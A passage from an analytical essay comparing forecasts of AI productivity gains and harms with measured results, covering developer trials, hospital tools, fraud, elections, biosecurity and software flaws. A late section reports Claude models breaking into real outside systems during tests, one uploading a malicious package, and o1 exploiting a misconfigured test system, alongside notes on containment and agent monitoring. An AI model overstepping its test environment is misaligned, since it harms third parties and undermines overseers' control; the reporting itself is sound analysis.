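| Economists | 39% less | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 80 |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 |

The uncertainty range for the measured figure runs from 2% to 39% more time, which barely excludes no effect and is far from any of the forecasts. The developers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and months of using it did not correct the error.

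Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, its output was unreliable, and the developers were too optimistic about when to use it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. That is about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, while the forecast was off by 43 minutes. Even with some time added for writing prompts, checking probably explains only part of the error. The rest seems to come from work that the developers expected AI to do well but that it did badly in these projects. That is partly an error about feasibility, so even a clean trial does not fully separate feasibility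 from the effort of integration.

The trial had only 16 developers, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, though those who had were slowed down by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for new projects or later models.

### What newer tools changed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both ranges include no change, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

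The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and other people refused to take part for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made these problems worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial no longer measures by how much.

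The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reported holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to describe. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the sort of well-defined task that developers were willing to submit.

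Developers' forecasts in the second experiment at least had the right sign. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI cut completion time by 12% on tasks developers had expected it to shorten substantially, and by 6% on all tasks. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps most, although the data are so noisy that the difference could be due to chance.

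Because the trials had become unreliable, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although the first trial was measuring a slowdown among other developers at about that time. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a similar figure for Anthropic by modelling, estimating that AI had more than doubled output per researcher, but some colleagues disagree with the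 assumptions.

### A task with a built-in check

People can also underestimate AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, on 95 freelance programmers in 2022. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Everyone had to write the same simple web server in JavaScript. Among the 70 who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a saving of 55.8% (uncertainty range 21% to 89%).

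Participants in Peng and colleagues' Copilot trial estimated the gain at 35% on average. They gave this estimate in an exit survey, so it is not a forecast, though half of them had not used Copilot and had only seen a one-minute video about it. Peng and colleagues describe the 35% as a productivity gain but compare it with the measured 55.8% cut in time. Taking 71 minutes instead of 161 means working about 2.3 times as fast, a productivity gain of over 120%. The participants' estimate was too low whether they meant time saved or productivity.

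*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of such trials, attributes the opposite results to one task being simple and self-contained while the others belonged to large projects. This explanation seems right but incomplete. The web server came with twelve automatic tests, which made errors easy to find, and nobody had to fit the code into anything else. But the freelancers also had less experience, and they earned up to $160 for finishing quickly and as little as $20 for finishing slowly, while METR paid its developers by the hour.

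### Note-taking and sepsis alerts in hospitals

Expectations about AI in hospitals mostly come from the companies that sell it. Lobentanzer quotes Microsoft's claim that DAX Copilot, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, saved five minutes per visit on average. In a study of another such tool, doctors spent 5.1 minutes on each note before they had it and 4.2 minutes afterwards. A saving of five minutes would have eliminated nearly all their note-writing, though Microsoft may have counted other work too.

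*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to keep their usual methods for two months. Doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Compared with the usual methods, Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, while DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could be due to chance. These averages include visits in which doctors did not use the tool. If Nabla made no difference to those visits, it cut note-writing time by about a third in the visits where doctors did use it. This is a rough estimate, because doctors chose when to use it.

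Doctors with either tool also scored better on measures of burnout and workload. They may value that more than any time saved, but these were secondary results that need confirming. Doctors' impressions of how much time they save are a poor substitute for measuring it. In a study of 252 physicians that Lobentanzer reviews, 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but their impressions were not associated with what the records showed.

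Epic's first model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was less accurate in independent tests than the company reported. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Such models are usually judged by the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. An independent test on 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients at the alert level tested. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined several studies and found 0.65.

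Epic's accuracy estimate differed from the independent researchers' at least partly because the two groups defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used a definition of its onset that they considered more relevant to patients.

Epic's second model did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found accuracy scores of 0.82 to 0.92, against the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. Part of the improvement came from extra integration work, in which each health system first tuned the model on its own patients' records. The hospitals also needed different alert settings to catch 60% of sepsis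 cases, with one sending alerts at a risk score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, so staff would still have to handle many false alarms, and a manager who budgeted from the accuracy score alone would not have planned for that work.

### Forecasts and results in 2026

The closest recent parallel to METR's first trial is in biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast a trial by the nonprofit Active Site before the results were in. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three molecular biology tasks, with or without access to AI models from mid-2025. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three tasks.

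| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the results cannot rule out a small benefit. The 27% forecast still looks far too high, since it would have meant about 20 successes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial's own report, also reports that novices with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, and the superforecasters made the most accurate. The pattern was reversed in the tournament questions on AI test scores, perhaps because superforecasters tend to expect less change whatever the subject.

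Most recruiters surveyed about a trial of AI job interviews underestimated the benefits. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real customer service jobs to an interview with a person or with an AI voice agent, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire. About half of the recruiters surveyed expected the two kinds of interview to lead to similar numbers of job offers, and a third expected fewer from AI, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those who started work were 6% more likely to stay at least 30 days. The recruiters may have been pessimistic because AI could take over part of their job. Their pessimism was partly justified, since they took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, as eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are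 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports.

Experience seems to correct expectations in some settings. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 students study an unfamiliar topic, some with AI allowed, and then take a test without it. Those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. When both groups estimated the effect of AI on their scores at the end of the experiment, the students who had been allowed AI came close and the others overestimated it. The developers in METR's trial, by contrast, misjudged the effect of AI about as much after using it as before.

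### Three proposed causes

Lobentanzer attributes the gap between expected and measured benefits mainly to partial adoption, time spent checking the output, and measures that do not match. The adoption threshold model from the reaper example can include the first two. Partial adoption reduces the number of uses, *n*, as when UCLA's doctors used their tools in a third of visits. Checking reduces the saving per use, *v*.

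Expected and measured benefits can differ because they measure different things. If a company advertises time saved on the whole visit and a trial times only the notes, the two figures will differ even if the tool costs nothing to integrate. Some of the comparisons in Lobentanzer's review have this problem. It compares IBM's figure of 96% agreement between its Watson system and a panel of cancer doctors with 48.9% in a Korean study, but the first figure is for lung cancer and the second for colon cancer.

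The review also overstates its evidence on checking. It concludes that checking uses up a substantial part of the saving in every controlled trial it covers, but the Copilot trial did not measure checking time, and in METR's recordings checking took 9% of the time. Lobentanzer's advice to subtract the cost of human oversight from any promised saving is still sensible, since the trials give managers little reason to assume that cost is small.

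### Measured benefits and first use

These trials measure how much a tool helps at the sites researchers chose, not which sites would have adopted it first. Researchers often choose the sites after the tool is already in use. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* describes the trial as the first rigorous evidence on a technology already in thousands of health facilities. Epic's first sepsis model was also widely used before independent researchers tested it.

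Adoption may therefore depend more on the benefit people expect or feel than on the one a trial would measure. Note-taking tools are already more common in American hospitals than AI that helps interpret images, although they saved less than a minute per note when measured. Several of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, and most kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down. By the second experiment, some would not work without AI even for pay. If perceived benefits do matter more, a forecaster predicting where AI would arrive first could have learned more by asking developers and doctors what they expected than from a trial, even though their expectations were wrong.

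Trials could still help to rank possible uses if the same researchers ran them in many places. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that average forecasts were too high but quite good at predicting which effects would be larger. Experts who overrate every use of AI might also put the uses in roughly the right order. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters to rank, say, twenty hospital departments by how much they would use a new tool, giving every department access on the same day, and recording who was still using it a year later. None of these trials did that, and it is getting harder to find departments that have not already started using popular tools.

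## Where harm was predicted and where it appeared

Researchers can run a controlled trial of a new tool with doctors but not with fraudsters. Anyone checking a forecast of harm therefore has to use messier records, such as police figures, child-protection statistics, companies' reports on their own users, and databases of news stories. Since 2018 several groups have published lists of the harms they expected from AI, so we can at least check whether the first harms appeared in the areas they listed.

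### The 2018 list of threats

In February 2017 specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. A year later *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described the threats to expect from technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

A fraudster can send one crude email to millions of people, very few of whom will reply, or study one person and write a message that is much more likely to work. Tailored messages took too much skilled labour to send in bulk. Brundage and colleagues mainly argued that AI would do that labour, so that more criminals could carry out tailored attacks and aim them at people who had not been worth the trouble. They added that an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

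This forecast has held up well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One network targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, making contact by replying to their posts about golf. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) lists other accounts that posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

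Brundage and colleagues also wrote short scenarios, which they warned were not definitive forecasts. The table pairs some of them with prominent early cases, which may not be the first.

| Scenario | Early case |
|---|---|
| Impersonating someone with a synthetic voice | 2019: a British energy firm sent about €220,000 to fraudsters after a call in a cloned voice |
| Fake video of a head of state | 2022: a video appeared to show Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender |
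| Posing as another person on a video call | 2024: an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a call with faked colleagues |
| AI that does much of the work of hacking | 2025: Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations |
| A cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a minister | None known |

The five-year period ended in early 2023. The voice and the fake president appeared within it, while the video call and the hacking campaign came one to three years late. Robot attacks by terrorists or lone individuals, which took up much of the section on physical security, have hardly appeared. Brundage and colleagues had noted that new software spreads within days or weeks, whereas robots and drones cost money to obtain. They could have used this difference to predict the order in which the threats would appear,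 but they did not.

Official figures can't show how much AI has added to fraud. The FBI's internet crime report for 2024 counted $16.6 billion in reported losses but had no separate total for crimes that involved AI.

The clearest miss was a harm that had already begun. In late 2017, people on Reddit started posting pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in. Brundage and colleagues mention these "deepfakes" in a passage on how online platforms control content, and treat them as an early sign that people would stop trusting video. *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a report by the deepfake-tracking company Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. The women in those videos were the first large group the technology harmed, but the 2018 list focused on voters and courts.

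### The 2020 ranking of crimes

Two years later, researchers at University College London had a panel rank AI crimes by how much concern they deserved over the next 15 years. The researchers collected 20 possible crimes from academic papers, news reports and fiction. According to the university's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), 31 people from universities, companies, the police, government and security agencies then spent two days ranking them. They weighed the harm a crime could do, the profit in it, how easy it was to commit and how hard it was to stop. ZDNet's *Evil AI* lists 19 of the 20 crimes.

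| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Deepfakes; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Moderate | Misuse of military robots; attack drones that fly themselves; cyberattacks that learn as they go; corrupting the data that AI learns from; fooling face recognition; shutting people out of online services; market manipulation; fraudulent "AI" products |
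| Low | Burglar robots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forged art or music |

The panel put deepfakes at the top, but it had in mind fakes that discredit a public figure or imitate a couple's son or daughter on a video call to get money. It did not name sexual images among the crimes, although Deeptrace had published its count the year before. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Companies file most of these reports and some look harder than others, so the abuse itself may have grown more or less than the number of reports.

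The panel's criteria may explain part of the omission. People who make fake nudes of classmates usually earn nothing, so the crime scores low on profit. The list of professions on the panel also doesn't include people who work with victims of sexual abuse. The panel could rank only the crimes that the researchers had collected from existing papers, news and fiction.

The rest of the ranking is hard to score because the panel ranked crimes by concern, not by which would appear first. Fake reviews were in the bottom group, yet by 2024 AI-written ones were common enough for the US Federal Trade Commission to include them in a ban. The panel may still have been right to rank them low, since a fake review does little damage. Nobody seems to have used a driverless car as a weapon, but the panel's 15-year period runs until 2035, and hardly any such cars existed in 2020.

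### GPT-2 and the wrong kind of propaganda

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, partly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misinformation. It released larger versions in stages until November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the meantime several outside researchers copied the model wholly or in part, so a determined propagandist would probably not have had to wait for OpenAI to release it.

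When the full model came out, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse, though misuse was clearly feasible. A partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous, smaller version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival institute that had also released a model in stages, praised OpenAI's intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review.

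OpenAI could see misuse of the successor, GPT-3, more clearly because customers used it through the company's servers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse it. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection around misleading political articles and malware, but it found a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles. The caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and the company came to think that short posts that boost misleading content might be the greater danger.

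### Elections

People continued to fear automated propaganda after GPT-2. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warned of misleading text produced at scale without human labour. It concluded that language models "will likely transform online influence operations", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tackles AI propaganda generated with tools like ChatGPT*. Nearly half of the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, and commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of the AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. The essay *Don't Panic Yet* collects these warnings and concludes that the predicted effects did not happen.

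The most detailed check is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Kapoor and Narayanan went through every case of AI use that the magazine WIRED had recorded in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. The most common purpose among those 39 was to improve campaign material, which accounted for 19 cases. In California, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. In the United States, crude fakes made without AI, such as a slowed-down recording of Kamala Harris, were seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

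Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, and they judged the intent themselves, so a second source is useful. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by an international panel of researchers on the information environment, collected 215 incidents, which occurred in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. The panel reports that 69% of incidents "were described as having a harmful role", compared with Kapoor and Narayanan's half. But the panel built its database from media coverage, and journalists' descriptions of harm do not measure whether anyone changed their vote.

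Foreign campaigns existed but reached few people. Defense One (2024) reported both officials' warnings and OpenAI's finding that none of the operations it had caught by May had achieved much impact. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations that year by October.

American campaigns began running AI-generated ads in large numbers only in 2026, two years after what people had called the first AI election. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) warned of the danger again a month before the midterms. Franz and Ridout (2026) found in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* that many of the ads did not disclose that campaigns had made them with AI. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that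 the number of AI-generated political ads had passed 200 by late October. Axios published Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) the same month.

After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements had not swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents deepfaked most, won his Senate race in Texas. His win is weak evidence, since his party did well everywhere and might have done slightly better without the fakes. But Javaid's finding agrees with older research. *Don't Panic Yet* cites 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. The $80 million was also only about half a per cent of the $15 billion that American campaigns spent in the 2024 cycle.

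*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because hidden and hostile fakes carry legal and reputational risks. Journalists and fact-checkers had expected political uses of AI to be deceptive.

The warnings about elections also paid too little attention to women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. In Brazil and Mexico in 2024, people used AI for gender-based abuse of politicians, and these candidates were disproportionately the targets of non-consensual content, according to International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*. As in 2017, the harm to people depicted in the fakes was clearer than the harm to viewers.

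### Biology

Forecasts about AI and biological weapons are much harder to check because the feared event is very rare and has not happened. Forecasters' errors so far have been about the steps that might lead to it.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

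Nobody will be able to tell from events whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better forecast. A yearly chance of 0.3% means one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, and 1.5% means one about every 67 years. If no such epidemic occurs in 2028, the two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.000009 and 0.0002, both close to the perfect score of 0.

In its survey on 2025, the AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are, a question that could be settled within a year. Epoch AI published the results.

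| Risk area | Change in OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three resolved questions give a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, but nearly two-thirds of the total error came from the question on biology and related fields. A model could reach the "high" level on that question by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and many forecasters did not expect that. Some also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a rise.

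These forecasters expected too little, while those who predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices expected too much. One explanation is that OpenAI was rating whether a model offered meaningful help, whereas the trial tested whether novices could get living cells to behave as the instructions described. The models also differed. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Epoch AI thinks the later GPT-5.2 met the standard.

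Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters again after they had seen the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasts of progress on tests were mostly too low, so these forecasts could be too low as well.

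### Software flaws and attacks

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to speed up the discovery of software flaws by both defenders and attackers. At the time, 62% of people surveyed at the Black Hat security conference believed somebody would use AI for attacks within twelve months, though Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case. The surge in discovery came in 2026. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

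The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the number of recorded flaws has grown. At that rate, attackers would exploit under 700 of fewer than 50,000 flaws, and 1,400 of 100,000. If the two years are comparable, attackers exploited about twice as many flaws in the later one. The number of victims may have grown by more or less than that, since one flaw can expose a handful of machines or millions.

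A scenario in the 2018 list now seems well judged. In it, large companies first use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software, criminals adopt the same methods a year or two later, and the worst damage falls on older devices that nobody updates. Defenders do seem to have been the first to use AI this way on a large scale, but they have had difficulty with repairs. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026).

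### Harm without an attacker

The 2018 report excluded accidents by design, and the London ranking covered only crimes. Several of the most serious harms that people have linked to AI since then did not involve a criminal.

Chatbots may harm the people who confide in them. Character.AI, whose customers talk to invented companions, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). A lawsuit doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) had warned that people who come to see a chatbot as human may rely on it in unsafe ways, but it did not say which users would suffer first. Companies could have worked out that lonely teenagers were likely customers for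 chatbot companions.

Warnings about over-reliance on computers in war go back further. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, wrote in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has given an answer, and that time pressure makes this worse. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the Maven system, from the software company Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

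The causes of that strike are disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outdated intelligence has led to strikes on the wrong buildings without any AI, so this strike is not yet a confirmed case of what Cummings described. Brundage and colleagues also imagined civilian deaths from AI in weapons, but in their worst case an enemy had hacked the server that directed the weapons.

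The newest kind of harm started in developers' own tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and finds no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

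A few people had predicted trouble of this sort. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argued in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that testing a very capable AI might be unsafe, because the system could tamper with its test environment or get out onto the internet. They expected this from machines at or above human level that had reasons of their own to escape. The 2026 models were instead trying to finish the exercise, and an ordinary configuration error let them out. A closer warning came in September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its o1 model had got round a fault in a hacking test by using a misconfigured part of the test system. The behaviour harmed nobody, and OpenAI called it benign.

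The broader forecasts hardly covered the possibility that a model under test would damage someone else's property. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its autonomy rating, but not about such damage. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports a similar gap at OpenAI, which was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, when METR's testing began. Some lawyers argue that even the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Regulators and forecasters had concentrated on what happens after a product's release.

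### False alarms

The best-known study of how often early warnings are wrong is a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They examined 88 supposed false alarms about health or the environment and found only four in which regulators had acted against a danger that proved not to be real. These were the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Most of the others were real risks, were still undecided, or had never led to regulation. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precautions.

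Four out of 88 is impressive partly because critics of regulation had supplied many of the cases and had reason to choose strong ones. But the definition of a false alarm excludes warnings that nobody acted on, even if the harm never appeared, so the figure measures how often precautions turn out to be needless, not how often predictions of harm fail. Most of the 2024 election warnings would be excluded, since few governments did much about them. GPT-2 comes closer to meeting the definition, because OpenAI did hold the model back and the feared misuse did not appear in those nine months. But fraudsters and propagandists later used its successors, so the warning may have been early rather than false.

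False alarms about AI seem to have cost little money, but they have drawn attention to the wrong places. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that the focus on AI distracts from older threats to elections, such as the intimidation of officials and rules that stop people voting. OpenAI's early safeguards targeted long political essays while its customers were writing medical spam. Past false alarms also don't prove that the next one will be false. Kapoor and Narayanan list fears about photo retouching that led to a bill in Congress in 1912, and similar fears before the 2020 election, but none of those technologies could hold a conversation with a voter.

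### Prevented harm

Warnings may also have looked wrong because people acted on them and prevented the harm. A Munich Security Conference analysis credits policy guardrails, industry norms, sceptical voters and weak technology with limiting harm to elections in 2024. OpenAI, for example, closed accounts, and the US Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind a fake robocall in President Biden's voice $6 million.

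Prevention is unlikely to explain most of the elections record. Guardrails on AI did not restrict cheap fakes made without it, which were available to anyone who wanted to deceive voters in 2024. Many people used them, and there is little sign that they decided elections either. By 2026, campaigns in a country with no federal rules on AI were using it openly, yet the feared effect on voters still had not appeared. Prevention matters more for covert foreign campaigns, some of which may have failed to build an audience because their accounts were closed early.

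In its biology trial with novices, Active Site removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models, and the novices who used AI still did no better than those with only the internet. Safeguards therefore can't be the main reason why models of mid-2025 gave beginners little practical help, though they could matter a great deal for later models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

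The best example of a warning that worked comes from software. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits with AI. Word had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers soon broke into decoy servers that a researcher had set up, so the danger was real, but there were no reports of mass exploitation by 26 October. Judged only by the damage, the warning would seem exaggerated.

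### Hidden harm

Incident records include only the harms that somebody noticed. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* lists 233 incidents for 2024 from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers compile largely from news stories. In the same year the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. A database entry may stand for a single mistake by a chatbot or for a kind of abuse with thousands of victims, so the number of entries is a poor guide to where most of the harm is.

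The bias affects some harms more than others. An election deepfake has to be public to work, so journalists are likely to find it. A teenager whose classmates share a fake nude may tell nobody, and people who lose their savings to a romance scam are often too ashamed to go to the police. The records probably understate the harm from sexual images more than the harms forecasters predicted, which makes the forecasters' omission of sexual images look worse.

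Because of these gaps, some influence operations may also have succeeded without being identified. OpenAI can see only its own users, so it cannot see a propagandist who runs a downloaded model. IPIE's panel could not find a source for almost half of its incidents. The finding that foreign campaigns had little reach covers only those that somebody caught, and careless campaigns are easier to catch. Over-reliance may be the most poorly recorded harm of all. If a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from a program, the patient's file will usually show only the doctor's decision.

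## How the record should change current forecasts

People who know this record well still disagree about how to use it. Some think forecasters should allow more time for organisations to change. Others think the recent mistake was to expect too little of AI, and a few doubt that older technologies are much of a guide to AI. Each view can explain the past, so it is more useful to ask which future results would count against it.

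### If organisations set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor, who divide progress into invention, innovation and diffusion, wrote in 2025 that AI would transform the economy over decades. They think progress is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers there have to test each version cautiously before they can learn from wider use. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities.

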